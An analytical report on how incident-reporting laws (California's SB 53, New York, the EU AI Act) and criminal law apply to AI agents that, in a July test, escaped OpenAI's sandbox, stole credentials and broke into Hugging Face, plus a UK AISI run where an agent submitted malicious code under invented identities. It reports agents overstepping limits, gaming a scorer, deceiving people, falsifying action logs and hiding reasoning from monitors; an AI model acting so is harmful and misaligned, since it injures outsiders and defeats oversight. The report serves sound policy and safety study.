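The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office gives the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

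SB 53's duty to report incidents covers all of a developer's frontier models, released or not, although some coverage has suggested that the law ignores models until their release. There could be a dispute about whether the duty covers a model that is still in training and has not yet passed the computing threshold.

### The four kinds applied to July

OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, which may have put a model's weights within their reach. The model-weights clause still does not cover the intrusion, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury as a result.

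The catastrophic-harm clause does not apply, because nobody has reported losses anywhere near $1 billion. The statute defines the risk by a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and a risk of that size has not materialised if the loss is a few days of engineers' time. One could argue that the clause covers "harm" of any size once a dangerous kind of event has begun, but that reading is strained given the definition.

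The loss-of-control clause comes closer to applying. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, though SB 53 does not define the term. OpenAI did not know where its agents were, which is a good argument that it had lost control. The company could reply that it could have switched them off at any time and had only failed to notice that it should. California would not need to settle this, because the clause also requires death or bodily injury.

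Only the deception clause could plausibly have applied, since it does not require anyone to be hurt. It raises three difficulties:

- The agents may not have deceived OpenAI. They reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service and used an unapproved channel for messages. Both got around the company's controls, but a burglar who climbs through an unlocked window has not deceived the owner. The state would need evidence that agents had hidden or disguised what they were doing.
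- The intrusion happened during an evaluation. But OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking of target programs, not deception of its own monitors, so the exception probably does not apply.
- The conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents breaking into a company that supplies software to much of the AI industry seems like good evidence of this. OpenAI could reply that the damage stayed small.

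KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that the law did not require OpenAI to report the hack and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation the company was running. The second claim is too broad, because the exclusion applies only to the statute's deception clause and depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit. If agents in the same test had caused a death, OpenAI would still have had to report it.

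*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also concluded that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Politico had already found in August that the event fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules that existed then. The state's conclusion is clearly right about the three clauses that require injury or catastrophic loss. It is reasonable on deception, but someone with access to the agents' transcripts might be able to argue against it.

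### How the harm requirement got in

The harm requirement was a concession to the bill's opponents. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis prepared shortly before the final votes, lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". One narrowed certain kinds of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". Others dropped mandatory independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, linked the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

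There is a reasonable case for a high threshold, because AI models misbehave in small ways all the time during testing, and an office that received a report of each one would struggle to find the serious ones. But injury is a poor measure of how serious a computer intrusion is, since an intrusion can expose many people's data without physically harming anyone. Whether anyone is injured also depends partly on luck. The same agents with the same stolen credentials could have done far more damage at a hospital, but either way the state would have just as much reason to want to know about the flaw that let them out.

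For now, the public mostly learns of such events when companies choose to disclose them. OpenAI did so on 21 July, and a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. KQED noted that several other large developers had announced no containment failures, but they may have had some that they did not disclose.

Even a report under SB 53 would not have informed the public. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office will publish only anonymised, combined information about them, in yearly reports starting in 2027. Members of the public can also submit reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one on 16 July without knowing whose agents it was dealing with. But the Office only has to review reports from developers and may ignore the others.

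SB 53 does cover conduct like July's in other ways. A large developer's framework must address risks from internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These duties apply before anything goes wrong, so they could have prompted OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its test environment, but the state would not have learned through them that agents had got out of it.

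### New York and Illinois

New York's first definition of a reportable incident would probably have covered what happened in July. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. Such incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. An incident could qualify even if nobody was hurt, but it had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

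Agents that escaped their test environment to attack Hugging Face, when nobody had told them to attack it, would fit both descriptions. OpenAI could still have disputed the evidence of increased risk, but its position would have been the harder one to defend. The first RAISE Act's as-if-human test was also broader than California's. It covered any crime under New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, while SB 53 lists four crimes.

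Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The legislature did so in early 2026, about six months before an event that would have tested the original, broader wording. The final version, due to take effect in January 2027, keeps the 72-hour deadline but closely follows California's definition of a critical safety incident. Autonomous conduct that injures nobody and causes no catastrophic loss is therefore reportable only if it meets the deception clause.

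Besides being shorter, the 72-hour deadline has the advantage that it can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, whereas California's 15 days start at discovery. OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before 20 July without recognising what they meant. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company little reason to investigate an odd alert quickly.

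Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by SB 53, and The Next Web says both have stronger requirements. New York's final act shows that stronger requirements can come without a broader definition of an incident. If Illinois kept California's conditions of injury or catastrophic loss, an intrusion like July's would be reportable there only as deception.

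### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a broader definition of harm. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

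Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This applies whether or not a person ordered the AI's conduct, and two of the four outcomes that make an incident serious involve no physical harm. An AI agent that shut down a power company's control systems could cause a serious incident even if nobody was injured. An agent that copied thousands of medical records could also cause one, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU.

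The Hugging Face intrusion is a doubtful case. The agents opened five datasets belonging to customers, which may have infringed someone's fundamental rights, depending on what the datasets contained. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, so the company might have argued that the exemption covered at least part of what happened.

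The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the act. OpenAI has signed it. The Code lists loss of control among the systemic risks that signatories must assess, and defines it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition tells companies which dangers to look for. An event can meet it without injuring anyone, but such an event is not automatically reportable.

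The Code's reporting rules are more useful for a case like July's. They give a signatory five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and they expressly cover cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights. Of the rules in force in 2026, this comes closest to clearly requiring a company to report a break-in by an AI system when nobody is hurt. A company could object that the Code only implements the AI Act, so a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the outcomes in the Act's definition. If the rule did apply, OpenAI's initial report would have been due on 25 July, while California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August.

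### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for "potential serious incidents" during training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout model development. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

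The two requests are different. OpenAI's published wording would require a company to watch for another incident like July's, but not necessarily to tell anyone about it, because it would keep the injury requirement in the incident definition. Its description of a serious incident would also exclude agents that wiped another company's servers without exposing confidential information, and agents that broke only into their own developer's network.

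Many critics focused on OpenAI's motives. Several outlets reported that the company had opposed the law it now wanted to strengthen. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* qualified this claim, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom warned about fragmented state regulation without naming SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored the bill, still found the company's account of its past support "a little funny". But he welcomed the request, because many policymakers did not yet understand that a model can be dangerous before release. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

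Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, objected that the cost of extra staff and monitoring could form a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the safeguards might be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). This has limited force against SB 53 as it stands, because the law applies only to companies that train a model above the computing threshold, which few small companies can afford to do. The objection would matter more if California lowered the threshold or other states copied the rules without one.

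The request came too late for the 2026 session, which ended on 31 August according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. He also signed two bills on independent checks of AI systems, neither of which changes what a developer must report. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

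The agencies' recommendations appeared in November. They would widen incident reporting and cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They were not yet law, but legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

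### A duty to report and a power to respond

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents but gives the authorities almost no power to act on the reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review them, and it or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The attorney general can seek penalties from a company that violates the law. But the Office cannot use SB 53 to halt a test, seize logs or send investigators into a company.

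If SB 53 had covered the intrusion, a report would have been due two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement, far too late to help stop the agents. An earlier report could have been more valuable. If OpenAI had had to report containment failures that had not yet harmed anyone, the state could have heard about the unauthorised internet access of late May weeks before the break-in and asked what the company was doing about it.

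The EU combines reporting with stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require a developer to reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers suit a product on the market better than a test that goes wrong within days, because the procedures take time and the act largely does not regulate pre-market testing.

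California's November recommendations would add a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could challenge the order in court after it took effect. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed.

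Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* explains that a developer would remain responsible for containing its model, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not act. Companies would need to work out tested procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training runs, disabling agents and cutting off access.

Even this power would have been hard to use in July, because until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, California would not have known which company to order to stop. The power would be more useful against a developer that knows its agents are loose but hesitates to stop an expensive training run. It would be less useful once a model has copied itself elsewhere, because models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to shut down, according to the recommendations.

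## Whether a model can intend harm, and how anyone could tell

Some of the rules described above, such as the air-crash rule and California's as-if-human test, depend on intent. An official who applies them to an AI system has to decide what "intent" could mean for it.

Asking whether a model intended harm can mean asking what outcome it was working towards, whether it has a mind that can deserve blame, or whether a court may classify its conduct as intentional regardless of what is going on inside it. These questions can have different answers. A two-year-old who snatches a toy is trying to get the toy, but nobody blames her as they would an adult. A company can legally commit fraud without having any mind beyond those of its staff.

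Investigators found fairly good evidence about what the Hugging Face agents were trying to do. Nobody has shown that the agents deserve blame, and philosophers disagree about what would show it. The legal question is partly a choice, and lawmakers can make that choice before philosophers agree.

### The intentional stance and its critics

The best-known account of how a machine can have aims comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance is to work from the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that the thing will work as its makers designed it, as most people do with an alarm clock. The intentional stance is to treat it as having beliefs and goals, and to expect it to do whatever would be rational given them.

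People take the intentional stance towards a chess computer without thinking about it. They can't follow its circuits or code, but they expect it to rescue a threatened queen. Dennett thought that if this way of predicting works reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and goals, and nothing further has to be present inside it.

John Searle objected that this makes minds far too common. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he pointed out that water runs downhill as if it were trying to reach the bottom, but it isn't trying to do anything. In his view, people have real intentions and machines have only "as-if" ones, which exist in people's descriptions of the machines. Ned Block objected in 1981 that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a vast stored list.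 Its replies would be as good as a person's, but it would have no intelligence of its own.

Dennett answered this sort of worry in *Real Patterns* (1991) by arguing that a pattern is real if someone who ignores it loses the ability to predict. Water's supposed goals don't pass this test very well, because they add nothing to an explanation based on gravity. The goals of the July agents pass it. Someone who knew only that a language model produces likely text could not have guessed that hundreds of agents would converge on one company, but someone who knew the agents were looking for information about a test might have.

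Searle and Block may still be right about minds. But their objections bear on blame, and leave the predictions standing.

Having an aim is not enough to make an agent blameworthy. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that a responsible agent must be able to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and act on at least some of them. It must also have come to see itself as a fair target of praise and blame. Other philosophers would add consciousness, or the capacity to suffer from punishment. An AI system might meet the requirement about reasons and fail the rest, so showing that it "knew" a rule would not settle whether it deserves blame for breaking that rule.

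### Law without machine minds

Lawyers have to deal with harm by AI systems whether or not these disputes are resolved. Many legal rules require *mens rea*, a specified state of mind (purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence). Ayres and Balkin (2024) pointed out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that if AI agents have no intentions in the human sense, a person who acts through an AI program might escape liability that depends on intention, because the program intended nothing and the person didn't do the act.

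Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which either compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done or presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their acts. Courts have long used such standards for people. Ayres and Balkin would apply them to the people and companies behind AI programs rather than to the programs, which they hold are not the responsible actors.

The argument for objective standards doesn't depend much on its premise that models lack intentions. Even if a future model had intentions, a company would still be wrong to avoid responsibility by delegating its work to that model. So a court can apply objective standards without an expert witness on machine consciousness, which is a practical advantage.

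Descriptions that leave out an AI system's aims work less well when an act is wrong because of its purpose. A trader who places an order and later cancels it has done nothing unusual. But if she meant from the start to cancel it, and placed it to mislead others about demand, she has committed spoofing, an offence in the United States. The two orders look the same from outside. If an AI system trades this way, an official who refuses to talk about its aims has little basis for telling the two cases apart.

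*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes using a list of factors to treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the AI a legal person. It relies partly on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the scheme separates *status* (whether something is a legal person), *attribution* (how the law assigns intent and responsibility) and *governance* (liability rules, regulation and insurance). Attribution "can operate without status", so a court could call a deception intentional and hold a developer or user responsible for it.

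Gervais and Nay mostly address a different question from Ayres and Balkin, although their views look opposed. Ayres and Balkin deny that a program has intentions as people do, while Gervais and Nay are willing to use the word "intention" for a legal purpose. Both pairs hold people and institutions responsible for the result. They do disagree about whether evidence of what an AI system was aiming at should affect the outcome of a case.

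Whether a model can intend harm should matter to anyone who wants AI agents to obey the law by design. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry about agents that take actions "that would be illegal if performed by humans", and want developers to build agents that obey human laws. But an agent can't reliably avoid spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, unless its designers can specify which purposes it must not have.

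### A test for means and side effects

Computer scientists have tried to supply such a specification. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, defines intention in terms of what an agent believes and how much it values each outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is what makes its chosen action better than the alternatives. This is the case if another action would be at least as good were the outcome going to happen anyway.

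Let *U(a)* be the value the agent expects from its chosen action *a*, and let *U(b, given O)* be the value it expects from an alternative *b* if outcome *O* comes about just as it would have under *a*. The agent intended *O* if *U(b, given O)* ≥ *U(a)* for some alternative *b*. If no single outcome passes this test, one looks for the smallest set of outcomes that passes it together.

Suppose an agent values passing a test at 10 points and cares about nothing else except its budget. It can break into a server and take the answers, which guarantees a pass but uses budget worth 1 point, so the break-in is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Or it can work honestly, which uses no extra budget but succeeds only one time in five, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The agent therefore breaks in, which also exposes some customers' data, but that makes no difference to the agent.

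| What would happen anyway | Value of breaking in | Value of honest work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 2 | Break in |
| The agent passes | 9 | 10 | Honest work |
| The agent receives the answers | 9 | 10 | Honest work |
| Customers' data becomes public | 9 | 2 | Break in |

If the agent is going to pass anyway, it has no reason to give up a point to break in, so passing was its aim. It also doesn't break in if someone gives it the answers, so taking them was a means to passing. But it still breaks in if the customers' data will become public regardless, so exposing the data was a side effect, however bad for the customers.

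An agent can also have more than one motive for the same act. Suppose the same agent values stolen passwords at 5 points because they might be useful later. Breaking in is now worth 10 + 5 − 1 = 14. If the agent is guaranteed a pass but not the passwords, honest work is worth 10, so it still breaks in. If it is guaranteed the passwords but not a pass, honest work is worth 2 + 5 = 7, and it again breaks in. It chooses honest work only if it is guaranteed both, because honest work is then worth 15. An investigator who tested one motive at a time would wrongly conclude that neither led to the break-in. This is why the definition allows for sets of outcomes.

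Language models don't come with a table showing how much they value each outcome. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues describe a way to infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour. The investigator makes an outcome certain whatever the agent does, tells the agent, and observes whether it changes course. If it does, that suggests it had been acting to bring the outcome about. The researchers tried this on language models and on simpler systems trained by reward. Investigators can learn about an agent's aims this way only if the agent understands and believes that the outcome is certain. They also have to run the test more than once, because a model can act differently each time.

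None of this requires the agent to be conscious. It also doesn't match the law exactly. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2022) adapts several categories from criminal law, including *oblique intent*, in which a person doesn't want a result but foresees that it is practically certain to follow. If the agent in the example knew that its break-in was bound to expose the data, a lawyer might count the exposure as obliquely intended, even though the table shows it to be a side effect.

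### What seemed to motivate the Hugging Face agents

METR and Redwood concluded that the agents in July's intrusion seemed to be looking for information about the *scorer*, the program that would mark their work, more than for an answer key. OpenAI had earlier reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR and Redwood found that explanation mostly wrong.

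Within hours of making contact with one another on 8 July, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they had read the published paper on the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer, and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not included that check. According to METR, agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for a way round the check they expected, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July.

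This is close to a natural version of the test in the table. The agents still attacked after they had the answers, so getting the answers can't have been the whole reason. As they saw it, they still lacked a way to have those answers accepted.

METR and Redwood also had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The AI systems recorded every reason for joining that they found in each agent's written reasoning, so one agent could be counted under several reasons.

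| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The theft story has some basis but is incomplete. When the AI systems had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR warned that these two motives are hard to separate, and its researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

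Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of a good score, because the results might help other agents, so seeking a good score for themselves doesn't explain everything they did. METR's researchers also found many agents that shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own task. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained its models to collaborate with other agents in some settings. This may account for the behaviour, but the investigation did not cover training.

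The transcripts also show how agents responded when they knew the attack was outside their tasks. One gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. A third asked the other agents whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when one objected that this would be manipulative. Across the roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

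The refusals matter on Fischer and Ravizza's account because they suggest that at least some of these agents could recognise a moral reason and act on it. But refusals are rare, and it is hard to say whether the agents that carried on had weighed the same reason and overridden it, or had merely produced the kind of sentence people write before doing something they shouldn't.

The obvious next step would be to give the same model the same test, tell it truthfully that its score is already settled, and see whether it still attacks, as Ward and colleagues describe. METR could not do this because about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, and OpenAI said that even its own researchers could no longer use it. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Readers who commented on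 the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to both limits. They also objected to METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, since the other 5 per cent of the agents ran on that model. METR itself reported that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Two weeks after the intrusion, a similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after their release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its cyber tests acted against people and organisations outside the test.

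AISI was comparing two simulated networks, on which it ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of these runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

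That is roughly one run in five for Mythos 5, but the figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, so they were not independent. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Willison (2026), who summarised the technical report on his weblog, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

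AISI attributes the actions to the agents' pursuit of the task. Nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone, and deception was a by-product. Schneier applied the term "genie behavior" to the AISI case in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A genie in a story grants a wish as spoken, even in ways the person would obviously have minded.

AISI's runs suggest that agents can misbehave even when they aren't stuck. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe, wrongly, that they couldn't solve the task within its limits. But in others, an agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the limits. The runs can't show whether guaranteed success would have kept agents within the limits, because no agent was offered it.

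AISI is also unsure what the agents believed. An agent can intend to deceive a real person only if it thinks there is one. In reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent judged it more likely than not that "GitHub", the website that hosted the project, "is genuinely real". It then seems to have decided that the project's developers were part of the exercise. It is fairly clear that the agent was trying to get the code approved, but unclear whom it thought it was dealing with. The test for means and side effects doesn't resolve this, because it takes an agent's beliefs as given. To investigate those beliefs, researchers would have to vary the evidence that the people were real and see whether the agent behaved differently.

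### What a model's written reasoning can prove

Much of the evidence above comes from *reasoning traces*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. A trace is also output from the model, and it may leave out what determined the model's behaviour. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Reasoning traces can be quite unfaithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings where a loophole rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it less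 than 2 per cent of the time.

A multiple-choice question is easy, though, and a model can use a hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that if a model can't do a task without writing out the intermediate steps, those steps have to appear somewhere in the text. The models they tested could learn to disguise such steps, but only with substantial help. A break-in that takes days and involves hundreds of agents is hard in this sense, so the July traces probably deserve more trust than the multiple-choice results suggest.

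Training also affects how reliable a model's written reasoning is as evidence. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that if they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, which makes the July traces better evidence than they would otherwise be.

The admissions in the traces are consistent with older findings. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) described models that gamed its tests even after writing that this wasn't what the user wanted. METR caught them with simple monitoring of their reasoning.

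A reasoning trace can seem sincere and still be a poor guide, because a sincere belief does little to excuse someone who ignored clear evidence against it. Anthropic examined an incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to disregard or misread such evidence, and described the conduct as reckless.

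Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot's talk about its own wishes is best understood as a character's lines. "This is only a simulation" might be such a line. But they also warned that a system playing a dangerous character could do as much harm as one that meant it, and the package was on PyPI whether or not the model was role-playing.

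A trace is strongest as evidence of aim when it fits what the agent did. The case that the July agents were targeting the scorer rests on 97 traces out of 100 and on the fact that they already had the answers. A trace that doesn't mention an aim is much weaker evidence that the agent lacked it. METR found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, as opposed to fooling the scorer or getting past automatic security checks. That is mildly reassuring, given how freely the agents wrote about everything else, but it doesn't rule out concealment, and METR was careful not to claim that it did. Agents had also falsified small parts of the record of their actions in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as trials, so the recorded actions also need checking against records kept elsewhere.

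### How evidence of aim helps responders

A farmer whose cattle keep breaking through a fence doesn't ask whether they are guilty. If she notices water on the other side, she knows which stretch they will break next, and that giving them a trough might stop them.

Responders can use evidence about an AI system's aim in the same way. An intruder who wants money will probably try to sell the stolen data or demand a ransom, so the victim prepares for a leak. Agents that want to pass a test will go wherever they expect to find information about it, and may leave once they stop expecting to. One of the main coordinating agents in July had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it was supposed to exploit. It sent others to look, they found no connection, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of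 budget.)

Shutting the agents out did not remove their aim. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, one agent mistook the resulting error for a sign that the service was overloaded and planned to wait until it recovered. By 13 July, agents had turned back to a server inside OpenAI and obtained administrator access to it. Someone who knew what the agents were after could have predicted that they would keep trying elsewhere, and that restarting the test with the same unsolvable exercises would risk a repeat. METR uses the test designers' estimate that agents could not exploit 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs in the intended way. Removing those exercises would have addressed the cause of the behaviour.

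Another precaution is to remove what a run leaves behind, because stopping it is not enough if later agents have the same goal and can use that material. In AISI's case, one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the material.

Such predictions can fail. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 44 were partly just exploring and 25 were following another agent's assignment, and either activity could lead an agent somewhere unrelated to the scorer. Responders should still cancel every exposed credential, whatever they believe about motive.

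Timing is the greater difficulty, because the traces were at OpenAI and METR's analysis of them appeared six weeks after the intrusion ended. A victim has only its own logs, but these show which files an intruder opened and which it passed over. Logs showing that an intruder ignored payment records and searched for material on a hacking test reveal a good deal about its aim before anyone reads its reasoning.

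## Criminal responsibility when no person ordered the act

Criminal courts try people and companies, so a prosecutor with good evidence of what an AI agent was trying to do still has no defendant. To charge anyone over the Hugging Face intrusion, the prosecutor would have to show that a person at OpenAI, or the company itself, committed an offence through the agents. The obvious offence is hacking, and what the agents did closely matches the US federal hacking statute. But the statute also requires a person who meant to get in, and nobody has found one.

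The resulting gap is fairly narrow. A criminal who sends an agent to steal from a server commits the same crime as one who types the commands himself. But carelessly losing control of an agent that then breaks in somewhere on its own probably isn't a crime in the United States or Britain.

### What the hacking statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 and has amended several times, is section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Three of its offences could apply to an intrusion like July's:

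- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and so obtaining information
- knowingly sending a program, code or command and so intentionally causing damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and so recklessly causing damage.

A variant of the last offence covers damage and loss that the intruder caused without even being reckless, but it too requires intentional access.

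The agents clearly accessed Hugging Face's computers. It is less clear whether OpenAI did, but a court would probably treat the agents as OpenAI's tools. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, which classes a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Despite the name, an AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts for another.

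Lack of authorisation is the easiest element to establish. Only Hugging Face could permit access to its systems, and it had not done so. The agents used stolen credentials.

The case fails on the requirement of intentional access. The agents' transcripts show that they were targeting Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff had set them to attack programs inside a test. If the agents are only tools, their aims do not count as anyone's intent. If they are more than tools, a prosecutor needs a rule that attributes their intent to the company, and the CFAA has none.

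Damage means an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. OpenAI could argue that there was little damage, since Hugging Face found no tampering with what it offers the public. But Hugging Face had to rebuild machines that an intruder had taken control of, which is a good argument that their integrity was impaired.

| Element | The agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes | Probably, through its tools |
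| No authorisation | Yes | Yes |
| Intention to access | Arguably, but software is not a "person" under the act | No evidence of it |
| Damage | Probably | Probably, if the access counts as OpenAI's |
| Recklessness about damage | No settled meaning for software | Arguable |

The offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access to a computer, and recklessness concerns only the damage. It fits someone who breaks into a hospital's computers out of curiosity and crashes them. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish rely on this offence to argue that a company could face charges if it deliberately disabled a model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks. But a company that never meant to break in falls outside the offence, however reckless its testing was.

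### An earlier experiment that escaped

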